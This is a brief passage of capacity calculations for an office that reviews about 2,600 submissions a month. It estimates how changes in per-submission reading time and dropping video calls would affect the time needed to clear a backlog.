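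At 23 minutes per submission, the office can read 2,608 submissions a month, only eight more than it receives. That leaves almost no time for the existing backlog, and growth of even 1% would start a new one. At 22.5 minutes per submission and with no video calls, the office would have 25 spare hours a month, enough to read 67 old submissions. A backlog of 1,000 would then take 15 months to clear.
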